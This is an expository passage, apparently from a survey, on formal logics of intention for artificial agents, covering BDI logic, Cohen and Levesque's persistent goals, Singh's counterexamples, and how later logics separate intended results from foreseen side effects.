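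A rule that takes so little computation will make mistakes. With a threshold of 3 for every factor, an alternative that is 2 better on each of five factors never reaches deliberation, while one that is 4 better on a single factor and far worse on the rest does. Cariani accepts such mistakes in principle, since a check that always predicted the result of deliberation would make deliberation redundant. He leaves the thresholds to the designer and says that simulations should compare his rule with its rivals, so its practical merits are not yet settled. He also thinks it matters little to a designer whether intentions reduce to beliefs and desires. If intentions do a different job, that is reason enough to store them separately.

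### A goal as a preference with all else equal

A designer may want to keep the simple goals of a planner and still check them against an agent's preferences. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, rejected the idea that any outcome with the goal is better than any outcome without it. A hungry monkey may want bananas, but it could prefer going without to getting a few poor ones after a long struggle. They compared only outcomes that match in every other respect. A condition g is a goal if

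(g, rest) is at least as good as (not g, rest)

for every possible way of filling in the rest. It is a *strict* goal if g also makes the outcome better in at least one case. By this definition "paid" is a strict goal for Bob, whereas the car's destruction is not, because it makes no difference to him. The comparison again depends on combinations that never occur. If the set of outcomes contained only what follows from lighting the fire and what follows from leaving the garage alone, no two outcomes would differ in a single respect, and nothing would count as a strict goal.

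Dana has two strict goals, although she acts for only one. Wellman and Doyle's definition allows this. They observed that goals in planning programs express both desire and commitment, but they deliberately defined only the desire.

Whether something is a goal can also depend on how the designer divides up the outcomes. Suppose someone likes wearing a raincoat when she is out in the rain and dislikes it otherwise. If "wearing a raincoat" and "out in the rain" are separate attributes, wearing a raincoat is not a goal, since it is better in one case and worse in the other. If the designer instead replaces "out in the rain" with two attributes, "raincoat and not out in the rain" and "no raincoat and not out in the rain", wearing a raincoat becomes a goal, though her preferences haven't changed. When she is not out in the rain, putting the coat on changes both new attributes, so the only comparison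 that holds everything else fixed is the one in the rain. This is a kind of sensitivity to description, but it comes from the designer's choice of attributes, not from how the agent thinks of what she is doing.

The definition also casts doubt on the routine planning step of splitting a goal of the form "A and B" into two subgoals, because A may be undesirable without B. And goals alone give only a partial ranking of outcomes. If Bob wants both the payment and an intact car, those two goals do not determine whether he should light the fire.

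### From a decision tree to intentions

In 1991 Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff worked out how to derive a representation of an agent's intentions from probabilities and utilities. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (Rao and Georgeff, 2013) uses the example of Phil, a member of the US House of Representatives. Phil is sure to keep his seat if he stands for it again, and keeping it has a utility of 200. If he stands for the Senate, he may win (utility 300) or lose (utility 100). He can first commission a poll on the switch, and the probability of a favourable result is 0.42.

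A *decision tree* for Phil has branches for his choices and branches for chance events. The conversion takes each chance event, makes one copy of the tree for every way it could turn out, and deletes the event from the copies. When no chance events remain, each copy is a possible world that contains only choices, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along the way. Phil's tree yields four worlds. Their probabilities here are illustrative except that the two with a favourable poll add up to 0.42:

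| Poll result | Senate race, if he stands | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Win | 0.24 |
| Favourable | Lose | 0.18 |
| Unfavourable | Win | 0.16 |
| Unfavourable | Lose | 0.42 |

Phil is now uncertain about which world he is in, but he chooses among the branches within each world. His *belief worlds* include every option he thinks he has, including retirement. His *goal worlds*, which represent his desires, are the same worlds without the branches he does not care to pursue, such as retirement. Each remaining path has a payoff. Phil then deliberates and keeps only the best plan from his goal worlds, which gives his *intention worlds*.

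After a favourable poll, standing for the Senate has an expected value of (0.24 × 300 + 0.18 × 100) / 0.42, or about 214, compared with 200 for standing for the House. After an unfavourable poll, standing for the Senate has an expected value of about 155, so Phil should stand for the House. Holding the poll and acting on the result has an expected value of 206, compared with 200 for skipping the poll and keeping his House seat. Phil therefore intends to hold the poll, then stand for the Senate if it is favourable and for the House if it is not.

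A more cautious Phil could use the *maximin* rule, which picks the option with the best worst case. Standing for the Senate could leave him with only 100, so he stands for the House whatever the poll says. The same beliefs and payoffs therefore produce a conditional intention under one rule and an unconditional one under the other. Maximin also creates a Buridan case, because holding the poll and skipping it are equally good if he will ignore the result. The procedure returns both plans without choosing between them.

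The intention worlds can guide later choices, as Bratman wanted. If Phil had already settled on the Senate, his next decision tree would have no branches for the House. Rao and Georgeff left for future work the question of when he should reconsider.

Their definition, under which an agent intends whatever holds in all of his intention worlds, creates a difficulty in Bob's case. Bob is certain that the fire will both bring the payment and destroy the car, so every path that remains after pruning contains both results, and he counts as intending both. His utilities distinguished the payment from the loss of the car, but the conversion loses that distinction.

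## Cohen and Levesque's logic of commitment

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, defined intention in terms of beliefs, goals and time. They used possible worlds only for beliefs and goals, and added conditions on when the agent can drop a goal, whereas Rao and Georgeff gave intentions their own set of worlds. Cohen and Levesque presented the logic as a specification for artificial agents and as an approximation to a theory of human action. Other researchers have used it in theories of teamwork and in software for industrial robots.

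### Belief, goal and time

A possible world in this logic is one complete timeline, with an event at each moment. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restates the system. For an agent x, an action a and a statement p, the main operators are:

- (BEL x p): x believes p, because p is true in every world compatible with her beliefs.
- (GOAL x p): p is true in every world that x has chosen.
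- (HAPPENS x a): x does a next.
- (DONE x a): x has just done a.

"a; b" means a followed by b. "p?" is a test that takes no time and succeeds only if p is true, so (HAPPENS x a; p?) means that x does a next and p is then true. Four abbreviations deal with time:

- ◇p: p is true now or at some later moment.
- □p: p is true now and always will be.
- (LATER p): p is false now but will be true at some point.
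- (BEFORE p q): if q ever becomes true, p becomes true no later than q does.

Suppose on Monday Bob thinks two futures are possible. In one he burns the garage on Friday, which gets him paid and destroys Alice's car. In the other he leaves the garage alone and neither happens. He has chosen the first, so it is his only goal world. He has the goal of being paid later, but he does not yet believe he will be, because he still thinks the second future is possible.

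Cohen and Levesque required every goal world to be one of the agent's belief worlds, a condition they called *realism*. An agent therefore cannot choose a future she believes impossible. Realism also has the odd consequence that anything she believes inevitable is one of her goals. If Bob is certain that it will rain on Thursday, it rains on Thursday in all his goal worlds. "Goal" here is closer to "part of the future I have settled for" than to "something I want". *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) uses CHOOSE instead of GOAL.

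### From goals to intentions

An *achievement goal* is a goal of making something true that the agent believes is not true yet:

```
(A-GOAL x p) ≡ (GOAL x (LATER p)) ∧ (BEL x ¬p)
```

A *persistent goal* adds commitment:

```
(P-GOAL x p) ≡ (A-GOAL x p) ∧
               [BEFORE ((BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p))
                       ¬(GOAL x (LATER p))]
```

The last condition means that x does not give up the goal until she believes that she has achieved it or that it will never be true. If Bob's insurer cancels the policy on Wednesday and he concludes he will never be paid, he can drop the goal and still have been committed to it. If he drops it on Thursday because he feels lazy, the condition is false, so he had an achievement goal on Monday but never a persistent one. In line with Kavka's view, a program that deletes "drink the toxin" from its plans a minute after storing it never had a persistent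 goal of drinking.

Rao and Georgeff, in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), call this kind of agent *fanatically* committed, and contrast her with one whose commitment is *relativized*. The relativized version has one more exit:

```
(P-R-GOAL x p q) ≡ (A-GOAL x p) ∧
                   [BEFORE ((BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p) ∨ (BEL x ¬q))
                           ¬(GOAL x (LATER p))]
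```

Here x may also drop the goal once she believes that q, her reason for having it, is false. The reason can be a belief or another of her intentions. If Bob is saving up for petrol only because he intends to burn the garage, he can stop saving when he no longer intends to burn it.

Cohen and Levesque defined two kinds of intention as persistent goals with a particular content. The first is an intention to do an action:

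```
(INTEND1 x a) ≡ (P-GOAL x (DONE x (BEL x (HAPPENS x a))?; a))
```

In words, x is committed to having done a immediately after believing that she was about to do it. The belief is there to rule out doing a unknowingly. The second kind is an intention to bring about a state of affairs:

```
(INTEND2 x p) ≡ (P-GOAL x ∃e (DONE x (B ∧ C)?; e; p?))

where  B = (BEL x ∃e' (HAPPENS x e'; p?))
       C = ¬(GOAL x ¬(HAPPENS x e; p?))
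```

In this case x is committed to having brought about p by some sequence of events e. Condition B is that, just before e, she believed she was about to do something that would bring about p, although she need not have known exactly what. Condition C is that she had not ruled out, in the future she chose, that e would bring about p.

Condition C deals with a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A man is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The thought of it upsets him so much that he has an accident and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He believed he was about to do something that would end in his uncle's death, but the accident happens in none of his goal worlds, so he has not done what he intended.

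INTEND1 has no comparable safeguard. Davidson's man who means to shake as a signal, and then shakes from nerves, may have believed an instant earlier that he was about to shake. If so, he has fulfilled his intention by the formula's standard, unless the designer treats nervous shaking as a different event. The formula requires the belief to come before the movement, but it doesn't require the intention to cause the movement in any particular way.

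These definitions make intentions persist in a way that the earlier representations did not. A goal condition doesn't determine how long an agent should keep the goal, and a utility ordering makes her keep a plan only while it ranks highest. The woman who settled on the nine o'clock train has no reason to drop her intention just because the ten o'clock is equally good, but a cancellation would give her one. With fanatical commitment, she cannot switch even if the ten o'clock turns out to be far better. A relativized commitment allows the switch if its reason is "no other train is much better". The designer has to supply that reason, and the logic contains no method for weighing the trains.

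### Little Nell

Commitment also bears on a puzzle about programs that plan. Thomason (2018), in *The little nell problem*, credits it to Drew McDermott, who formulated it in 1982, well before he released PDDL. A villain has tied Nell to a railway track and a train is coming. Dudley, her rescuer, reasons as follows:

1. Nell is going to be crushed, so I will plan to move her.
2. I will carry out this plan, so Nell is going to be safe.
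3. I made the plan because she was going to be crushed. That is no longer true, so I can delete the plan.
4. Without the plan, Nell is going to be crushed, so I will plan to move her.

Dudley can repeat this loop until the train arrives. He mistakenly treats the expected success of his plan as a reason to abandon it.

Let p be "Nell is safe". After step 2, Dudley believes (LATER p), which means that Nell is not safe now but will be. He can drop his persistent goal only if he believes p or □¬p, and he believes neither. Realism supports the same result. Since he believes that Nell will be safe later, she is safe later in all his goal worlds, so this belief alone cannot remove the goal.

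The loop can return if the designer chooses the wrong reason for a relativized commitment. Suppose Dudley is committed to saving Nell relative to q, "Nell is going to be crushed". After step 2 he believes q is false, so the definition permits him to give up the rescue. A safer reason is "Nell will be crushed unless someone moves her", which is still true after he has made his plan.

Dudley should react differently if someone else is about to help. Cohen and Levesque proved that if an agent always believes something can be achieved only once, the agent cannot intend to achieve it while believing that someone else will. So if Dudley becomes certain that a signalman will free Nell, and that nobody can free her twice, he cannot also intend to free her himself. Thomason proposed another solution to the problem decades later.

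### Foreseen results and persistent goals

Realism causes trouble with side effects. It implies the following law:

(GOAL x p) ∧ (BEL x (p → q)) → (GOAL x q)

Every goal world is a belief world, so if x believes that p brings q with it, q is true in every goal world where p is true. *Hyperintensional Intention* (Khaitovich and Özgün 2025) repeats a classic example in which someone goes to the dentist for a filling and expects pain. She does not intend to be in pain, but in this logic pain is one of her goals because she believes it comes with the filling. Likewise, Bob has the goal of destroying Alice's car. Since he believes the car is intact now, its destruction is even an achievement goal.

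Cohen and Levesque replied that the agent need not be *committed* to such results. Persistent goals do not obey the law, even if x always believes that p implies q. Suppose the patient learns that the dentist has a good anaesthetic. She stops expecting pain and drops the goal of having it, but keeps the goal of having the tooth filled. She was never committed to the pain, because she drops that goal while believing neither that she is in pain nor that she never will be.

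This works for the patient because she changes her mind before the treatment, but Bob might not. In the table, which compares two possible weeks, "destroyed" means "destroyed by fire", because most cars are scrapped eventually.

| | Nothing unexpected happens | Alice moves her car on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Bob expects the fire to bring the payment and destroy the car | The same |
| Wednesday | No change | He drops the goal of the car's destruction, while believing the car intact and still possible to burn |
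| Friday | He lights the fire and comes to believe that he has the payment and the car is gone | He lights the fire and comes to believe that he has the payment |
| Persistent goal of payment | Yes | Yes |
| Persistent goal of destruction | Yes | No |

In the uneventful week, Bob keeps the goal of destroying the car until he believes it destroyed, which is all the definition requires. If he also expects on Monday to know, when he lights the fire, what it is about to do, he satisfies INTEND2 as well. Yet his state of mind on Monday is the same in both columns. Whether he was committed to destroying the car depends on what Alice does on Wednesday, which has nothing to do with his purpose.

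Each timeline in this logic has only one continuation, and the BEFORE condition applies only to that one, so it doesn't help to reply that Bob *would* have dropped the goal if Alice had moved her car. Creel and colleagues keep the definition of a persistent goal and concede that it excludes side effects "for the wrong reasons". Later logicians have tried to exclude side effects for better reasons.

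Dana is also committed to both results if she carries out her plan without interruption. Making her commitment to burning the garage relative to the payment does not single out the payment as her reason. It only adds a condition under which she may drop the goal, which makes the definition easier to satisfy. Anyone who has a persistent goal therefore also has it relative to every possible q. If Dana never wavers, she is committed to burning the garage relative to the payment, the car's destruction, and even something unrelated, such as the price of tea, so the formula is true whether or not the designer writes in her actual reason.

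The logic does somewhat better on the description test. An action is a sequence of events, so if flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are the same event, then under INTEND1 Davidson's man, who intends to flip the switch, also intends to alert the prowler. INTEND2 can separate the two intentions if the modeller represents the light being on and the prowler being alerted as different results. The man has no belief that connects the switch with a prowler, so he need not have the goal of alerting one. INTEND2 still cannot separate logically equivalent results, because anyone with a persistent goal of one also has a persistent goal of the other.

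### What the agent must remember and keep consistent

The logic describes an agent who remembers what she has just done more reliably than most people do. She believes that she has just done a basic action if and only if she has. If she believes that an action of hers will make p true, she also believes that she will realise afterwards that p is true. For each of her basic actions, she believes either that she is about to do it or that she is not.

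A goal that an agent forgets also fails to be persistent, because an agent can drop a persistent goal only after coming to believe that it has been achieved or is impossible. Suppose Bob plans on Monday to burn the garage, completely forgets the plan on Wednesday, and finds a note about it on Thursday. His goal on Monday was not persistent, even if he goes on to burn the garage as planned.

An agent's beliefs must be consistent, and she believes every logical truth and whatever follows from her beliefs. Her goals must be consistent too, so there is at least one goal world in which all of them come true. By realism, that world is also compatible with her beliefs. This requirement is close to Bratman's strong consistency. A woman who has time today for only basketball or her paper cannot have both as goals. But an agent can have two persistent goals without having their conjunction as a persistent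 goal, because the two may come true at different times. For example, she can be committed to being in Paris one day and in Rome another without being committed to being in both at once.

Real agents cannot work out all the consequences of their beliefs. In *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, Singh argues that a theory of commitment has to suit the rationality of limited agents, and criticizes Cohen and Levesque's definition on these grounds.

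### Singh's counterexamples

One of Munindar Singh's best-known criticisms, from a 1992 paper, concerns Cohen and Levesque's assumption that nobody pursues a goal forever, which they wrote as ◇¬(GOAL x (LATER p)). Cohen and Levesque used it to prove that a persistent goal eventually comes true if the agent is never wrong when she believes it has come true, and does not come to believe it impossible before dropping it.

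Singh took as his p the proposition that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, is on top of Mount Everest. He supposed that he had a persistent goal of p, that he never believed p falsely, and that he never came to believe it impossible. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Nobody pursues a goal for ever, so Singh eventually drops this one.
2. Because the goal is persistent, he must by then have believed either that Kohl is on the summit or that Kohl never will be.
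3. He never believes that Kohl never will be, so he comes to believe that Kohl is there.
4. He is never wrong about this, so Kohl is there.

Neither man has to do anything, and Kohl need not know about the goal. The theorem looks less absurd when stated as its contrapositive. If Kohl never climbs Everest, anyone committed to his doing so must eventually either conclude that he never will or mistakenly think that he has. That is a reasonable claim about how commitments end. But Singh's complaint still stands, because the theorem includes nothing about the agent's ability or efforts, which normally connect an intention with its result.

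Creel and colleagues therefore assume that agents don't put things off forever. On this assumption, an agent with a persistent goal will eventually believe that she is about to do something that achieves it, unless she comes to think it impossible. If she is right, she succeeds by acting. This restores the role of action in the theorem, but it also requires Singh to eventually believe that he is about to put Kohl on the summit, and most people with such a goal would never have a plan that good.

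Singh also showed that, in Cohen and Levesque's theory, an agent cannot intend to repeat what she has just done. Suppose a farmer believed he was about to raise alfalfa, and then raised it this season. INTEND1 requires him to believe that he has not just done this, so he cannot intend to raise alfalfa again next season. But he can intend to raise alfalfa and then beans, which contradicts their claim that someone who intends to do a and then b also intends to do a.

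Creel replies that people intend actions for their results, which differ each time. A woodcutter makes a deeper cut with every stroke, and someone who rings an alarm twice warns whoever is within earshot at each moment. The revised definition therefore includes an expected outcome in every intended action. This fits the woodcutter well, but Creel and colleagues conclude from it that agents should not intend actions for their own sake. However, someone who drums her fingers on a desk for no particular reason does so intentionally, and she may well repeat the action.

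Singh's last example is a man who runs a cafeteria and has two orders, one for coffee and one for tea. To serve either, he picks up a cup, pours the drink and takes it to the table. He picks up a cup before deciding which drink to pour, perhaps because he does not know which is ready, and then serves the coffee. Under INTEND1 he has not fulfilled his intention, because when he picked up the cup he did not believe he was about to carry out the whole sequence for serving coffee.

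Creel answers this by distinguishing weak from strong intentions. A weak intention is a commitment to having done something oneself, without a settled plan. A strong one adds the belief that one is about to do it. The man in the cafeteria has weak intentions to serve both drinks, and he forms a strong intention to serve coffee when he reaches the pot. But a weak intention no longer requires the agent to have any particular belief before acting, so it can again be fulfilled by accident. Chisholm's driver, who ran over his uncle by mistake, counts as having fulfilled his weak intention to kill him.

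## Logics that separate intended results from foreseen side effects

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, the dental patient has no commitment to being in pain, because she later hears about an anaesthetic and stops expecting pain. But even if the dentist had no anaesthetic and the patient expected pain until the drilling started, she would not intend it. A logic of intention should give this result from her state of mind when she books the appointment, whatever happens afterwards.

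### Four closure principles

Logicians treat this as a problem about *closure*, the property that an agent who intends one thing also counts as intending anything that follows from it or is equivalent to it. Khaitovich and Özgün distinguish four closure principles. In their notation, Iφ means that the agent intends φ, and ⊞φ means that φ is necessary or, in some examples, that the agent knows φ. The symbol ⊨ marks a formula as valid.

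- *Logical entailment*: if ⊨ φ → ψ, then ⊨ Iφ → Iψ
- *Necessary entailment*: ⊨ ⊞(φ → ψ) → (Iφ → Iψ)
- *Logical equivalence*: if ⊨ φ ↔ ψ, then ⊨ Iφ ↔ Iψ
- *Necessary equivalence*: ⊨ ⊞(φ ↔ ψ) → (Iφ ↔ Iψ)

The patient knows that a filling brings pain, so closure under necessary entailment makes her intend the pain. If she also knows that nothing else will hurt her that day, "my tooth is filled" and "I am in pain" are equivalent as far as she knows, so closure under necessary equivalence also makes her intend the pain. "My tooth is filled" logically entails "my tooth is filled or the dentist breaks my jaw", so closure under logical entailment makes her intend that too, which is an odd thing to intend. "My tooth is filled" is also logically equivalent to "my tooth is filled, and I either am or am not in pain", so closure under logical equivalence would bring pain into the content of her intention,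 although it would not make her intend to suffer.

In a second dental example from Khaitovich and Özgün, a patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment, and treatment reduces the chance to 50 per cent. If he agrees to it, he intends to have a 50 per cent chance of saving his teeth but does not intend to have a 50 per cent chance of losing them, although he knows the two are equivalent.

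Some failures of closure are due to ignorance. Someone can intend to keep to a vegan diet without intending to avoid cysteine, because she has never heard of it. A logician can set such cases aside by describing an ideal reasoner who knows all the consequences of her beliefs. But the dental patients know the consequences, so closure is unacceptable for intention even as an idealisation.

Abandoning closure entirely would be a mistake. Beddor and Goldstein point out in *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention* that something is wrong with Ana if she intends to ski at both Zermatt and Chamonix this winter but does not intend to ski at Chamonix. Something is also wrong with Barry if he intends to cook a feast and is certain that he must go to the grocery shop first, but does not intend to go. A good logic has to count Barry's shopping as intended without also counting the patient's pain.

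### Why possible worlds force closure

The usual way to represent an attitude is with a set of possible worlds. For intention, these are the worlds in which the agent carries out everything she intends, and an agent intends φ if φ is true in all of them:

Iφ is true if and only if Con ⊆ ⟦φ⟧

Con is the set of intention worlds, and ⟦φ⟧ is the set of worlds in which φ is true. An agent intends φ when Con ⊆ ⟦φ⟧. If φ entails ψ, every world in ⟦φ⟧ is also in ⟦ψ⟧, so Con ⊆ ⟦ψ⟧ and the agent also intends ψ. Under this definition, intention is therefore closed under logical entailment.

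Whether an agent's intentions are closed under her beliefs depends on which worlds can be her intention worlds. If they must all be worlds that she believes possible, as Cohen and Levesque required of goal worlds, then Barry intends to go to the grocery shop, which is the right result. But the patient also intends the pain, and anyone who believes that the Western Roman Empire fell in 476 intends that it fell then.

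### Rao and Georgeff's extra worlds

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, made intention a basic attitude alongside belief and goals. In their logic, as in Phil's case, each world is a tree of the agent's options. Every belief world must have a pruned version among the goal worlds, and every goal world must have one among the intention worlds. There can also be goal and intention worlds that are not pruned versions of any world the agent believes possible.

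The patient has at least two intention worlds. One comes from her beliefs and contains a filling and pain. The other contains a filling without pain, even though she thinks this impossible. She intends the filling because she gets it in both worlds. Since she is in pain in only one, she does not intend the pain, no matter how firmly or for how long she expects it. Similarly, a designer can give Bob an intention world in which the fire brings the payment and leaves Alice's car intact. Bob's intentions on Monday then no longer depend on whether Alice moves the car on Wednesday.

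The earlier conversion of Phil's decision tree could not do this. In their paper on deliberation, Rao and Georgeff also required every intention world to correspond to a belief world, which excludes the extra worlds.

Since intention is a basic attitude in the 1991 logic, the rules for keeping an intention are separate axioms:

- A *blindly committed* agent keeps her intention until she believes she has achieved it.
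- A *single-minded* agent also drops it if she stops believing that it is still an option.
- An *open-minded* agent keeps it until she believes she has achieved it or it is no longer one of her goals.

If the insurer cancels Bob's policy and he concludes that he can no longer be paid, he drops the intention if he is single-minded but keeps it if he is blindly committed.

The extra worlds also allow an agent to intend an end without intending the means he believes it requires. The patient's belief that pain accompanies a filling and Barry's belief that a feast requires shopping both have the form "inevitably, whenever p is true, q is true." Rao and Georgeff proved that an agent can have such a belief and intend p without intending q, so Barry can intend the feast without intending to shop. Beddor and Goldstein make the same objection to theories that require intention worlds only to overlap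 with belief worlds.

The operator is also still closed under logical entailment, so an agent intends every logical truth, and if she intends both p and "p → q", she intends q. In a companion paper, *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* (1991), Rao and Georgeff claimed that their logic solves all the side-effect problems, but conceded that it models only a weak form of Bratman's *asymmetry thesis*. According to this thesis, it is irrational to intend something while believing that one will not do it, but not to intend it without believing that one will.

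### Konolige and Pollack's represented intentions

*A Representationalist Theory of Intention* (Kurt Konolige and Martha Pollack, 1993) drops the rule that an agent intends whatever is true throughout one set of worlds. Instead, the agent has a collection of separate intentions and intends only what is in the collection. The content of each intention is the set of worlds in which it would be fulfilled. The worlds in which the patient has a filling differ from those in which she is in pain, so an intention to have the filling is not an intention to be in pain. This blocks closure under entailment without requiring a world in which the filling is painless, which she believes is impossible.

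The collection also has a structure that records which intentions serve as means to others. Dana's structure would connect lighting the fire to the payment, and her twin's would connect it to the loss of the car. The structure resembles a planner's causal links but records the agent's own purpose. The designer has to supply the right connection, as with the planner's goal.

Intention is still closed under equivalence, because two statements that are true in exactly the same worlds have the same content. If Bob gets the payment in exactly the worlds where the car is destroyed, an intention that Bob get the payment is also an intention that the car be destroyed.

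Other logicians have limited an agent's intentions to contents that she is aware of or can grasp. Khaitovich and Özgün point out that this doesn't exclude foreseen side effects, since the patient is aware that the filling will hurt.

### Intention as an answer to a practical question

Konolige and Pollack's collection does not explain why it includes the payment but not the loss of the car. Beddor and Goldstein's explanation is that people settle what to do when they form intentions, so they can intend only what bears on the question they are settling.

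They represent this question, the agent's *decision problem*, as a *partition*, a division of the worlds into cells that do not overlap and together include every world. If Barry is choosing between hamburgers, halibut and risotto, each dish has its own cell. Statements have partitions too. The *subject matter* of a simple statement is its division of the worlds into those where it is true and those where it is false. The subject matter of "p and q", or of "p or q", combines the divisions for p and q, and so has up to four cells. Negation makes no difference. An agent intends φ if and only if:

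1. φ is true in all her intention worlds, and
2. the subject matter of φ is part of her decision problem, which means that each cell of the subject matter is a cell, or a union of cells, of the decision problem.

Beddor and Goldstein began with a simpler second condition, which required only that the set of worlds where φ is true be a union of cells. Under that condition, Ana's decision problem could consist of just two cells, "ski at both resorts" and "do not ski at both", so she could intend to ski at both without intending to ski at Chamonix. Using subject matters prevents this, because the subject matter of "ski at both resorts" includes that of skiing at each resort.

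Decision problems are subject to two constraints. First, an agent cannot rationally deliberate about something she is convinced she cannot control, so the police can intend to arrest whoever committed the murder without intending there to have been a murder. Second, if a result is part of the decision problem, so is anything the agent believes to be a necessary means to it. Beddor and Goldstein also require all intention worlds to be compatible with the agent's beliefs. Together with the second constraint, this implies that Barry intends to shop.

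If Carol intends to get drunk and believes that she has to buy alcohol to do so, she must also intend to buy it. This requirement doesn't extend to side effects, so she need not intend the hangover she foresees. Beddor and Goldstein defend this difference by pointing out that deliberation takes effort, and that considering whether to have a hangover, unlike considering whether to buy alcohol, doesn't make Carol more likely to get drunk.

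These logics also assume that people intend propositions. A philosopher on the programme of the Australasian Association of Philosophy conference (AAP, 2026) argues instead that settling a practical question requires a mental state with imperative content, closer to "burn the garage" than to "the garage burns".

### Bob's case, calculated twice

Suppose first that payment without a destroyed car is possible, and that there are four worlds:

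| World | Fire | Payment | Car destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | No |

Bob is certain that a fire will have both results, so he believes only worlds 1 and 4 possible, and his one intention world is world 1. His decision problem concerns the fire and the payment:

D = {{1, 2}, {3}, {4}}

- *Payment*: true in world 1. Its subject matter is {{1, 2}, {3, 4}}. The cell {1, 2} belongs to D, and {3, 4} is the union of {3} and {4}. Bob intends the payment.
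- *Fire*: true in world 1. Its subject matter is {{1, 2, 3}, {4}}, and both cells are unions of cells of D. Bob intends to light the fire.
- *Car destroyed*: true in world 1. Its subject matter is {{1, 3}, {2, 4}}. No union of cells of D contains world 1 without world 2, so Bob does not intend to destroy the car.

Carl's decision problem, {{1, 3}, {2}, {4}}, has the opposite result. He intends the fire and the loss of the car but not the payment.

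Now suppose that the payment and the loss of the car coincide in every world, so only worlds 1 and 4 remain. "Payment" and "car destroyed" then have the same subject matter, {{1}, {4}}. Either that subject matter is part of Bob's decision problem or it isn't, so he intends both or neither. He intends the payment, so he also intends to destroy the car.

The second calculation matters even if payment without a destroyed car is possible, because Beddor and Goldstein compare cells only within some region of the worlds. They suggest that this region could be the worlds compatible with the agent's beliefs. For Bob these are worlds 1 and 4, so the theory again implies that he intends both results. Beddor and Goldstein criticise a rival theory by the linguist Irene Heim because it does not separate results that the agent believes always occur together. Their example is a bomber who believes that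 civilians will die if and only if a factory is bombed. With this choice of region, their own theory has the same fault. It gives the right result for Bob only if the region includes possibilities he has ruled out.

### Adding topics to the worlds

Khaitovich and Özgün argue that even the widest region is not enough, because some results coincide in every relevant world. In one example, a monarch necessarily spends all tax money on official ceremonies. "My taxes are paid" is then true in the same worlds as "my paid taxes are spent on ceremonies". A citizen who wants to stay out of trouble may intend the first without intending the second. No partition can separate these two results, because a partition only groups worlds.

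Under partitions, agents also count as intending too much when statements are not equivalent. Suppose a clerk at a station with two platforms has 48 tickets, one for each platform and hour. A customer asks for train (2;13), which the clerk knows leaves from platform 2 at 13:00. The clerk is looking for a ticket number and does not care about the platform or time. But if each ticket has its own cell, "platform 2" is a union of 24 cells and "13:00" is a union of two, so the clerk counts as intending a ticket from platform 2 and a ticket for 13:00.

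Khaitovich and Özgün's logic is *hyperintensional*, meaning that it can distinguish statements that are true in exactly the same worlds. (Two names for one man raise a related problem.) It treats decision problems as basic objects instead of divisions of worlds. The operation ⊕ combines two problems into a larger one, and a is part of b if a ⊕ b = b. A function s gives, for each atomic statement, the problems to which bringing it about would be at least a partial solution. If a statement helps to solve a problem, it also helps to solve any larger problem that includes it. The function extends to complex statements as follows:

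- s(¬φ) = s(φ)
- s(φ ∨ ψ) = s(φ) ∩ s(ψ)
- s(φ ∧ ψ) = {a ⊕ b : a is in s(φ) and b is in s(ψ)}

Finally, f(w) is the problem that the agent is solving in world w, and R(w) is the set of her intention worlds, which is never empty. The definition of intention is:

Iφ is true at w if and only if R(w) ⊆ ⟦φ⟧ and f(w) ∈ s(φ)

Let a be the problem of getting money, b the problem of what to do about Alice's car, and c = a ⊕ b. Then s(payment) = {a, c} and s(car destroyed) = {b, c}. Bob is solving a, so he intends the payment and not the car's destruction, even if both happen in exactly the same worlds. Carl is solving b, so he intends the destruction and not the payment. Someone who acts for both results is solving c and intends both.

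The second condition reduces to the rule that a complex statement helps to solve the agent's problem exactly when every atomic statement in it does. The patient can therefore intend to have her tooth filled without intending "my tooth is filled, and I either am or am not in pain", because the longer statement mentions pain. If two equivalent statements contain the same atomic statements, the agent still intends both or neither.

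The logic keeps two principles that many philosophers expect of rational intentions. The first, *consistency*, is that nobody intends both φ and not-φ. The second, *agglomeration*, is that an agent who intends φ and intends ψ also intends "φ and ψ". The converse also holds. Agglomeration is controversial, and Goldstein had argued against it elsewhere with a case like Ana's. She intends to ski at each of fifteen resorts but knows that she often tries to pack too much into one season, so it seems possible that she doesn't intend to ski at all fifteen.

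The logic also has a restricted form of closure, in which an agent intends a necessary consequence of what she intends if that consequence is also a partial solution to her problem. But unlike Beddor and Goldstein's theory, the logic does not require necessary means to be part of the problem. If the designer sets s(fire) to {b, c}, Bob intends the payment but not the fire he needs to get it. To prevent this, the designer has to add a to s(fire) by hand.

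### Who supplies the decision problem?

Khaitovich and Özgün explain the failures of closure under equivalence in terms of control. The citizen controls whether she pays her taxes, but not how the monarch spends them. The dental patient controls whether his risk falls to 50 per cent, but not the risk that remains. Their logic has no operator for control, which they leave for future work.

This explanation does not fit Bob. He can save the car by leaving the garage alone, so he controls what happens to it at least as much as he controls a payment that the insurer has to make. Khaitovich and Özgün mention a view on which an agent controls a result only if her action is central to explaining why it happens, but the fire explains both the payment and the loss of the car. Control does not explain the clerk's case either, and there Khaitovich and Özgün appeal instead to what the clerk is focusing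 on. Beddor and Goldstein acknowledge the difference in a footnote and suggest a separate "control problem", which would include Carol's hangover even though her decision problem does not.

A critic can therefore object that both theories merely record the distinction between intended and foreseen results. The modeller leaves the car out of Bob's decision problem, and the logic implies that he does not intend to destroy it. Beddor and Goldstein reply that their constraints follow from the nature of a decision problem, which contains only actions the agent is deliberating about. This reply works well for police officers who cannot deliberate about whether there was a murder, but less well for side effects. Carol might think carefully about the hangover and decide to drink anyway. If her decision problem contains everything she considered, it includes the hangover, and she counts as intending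 it.

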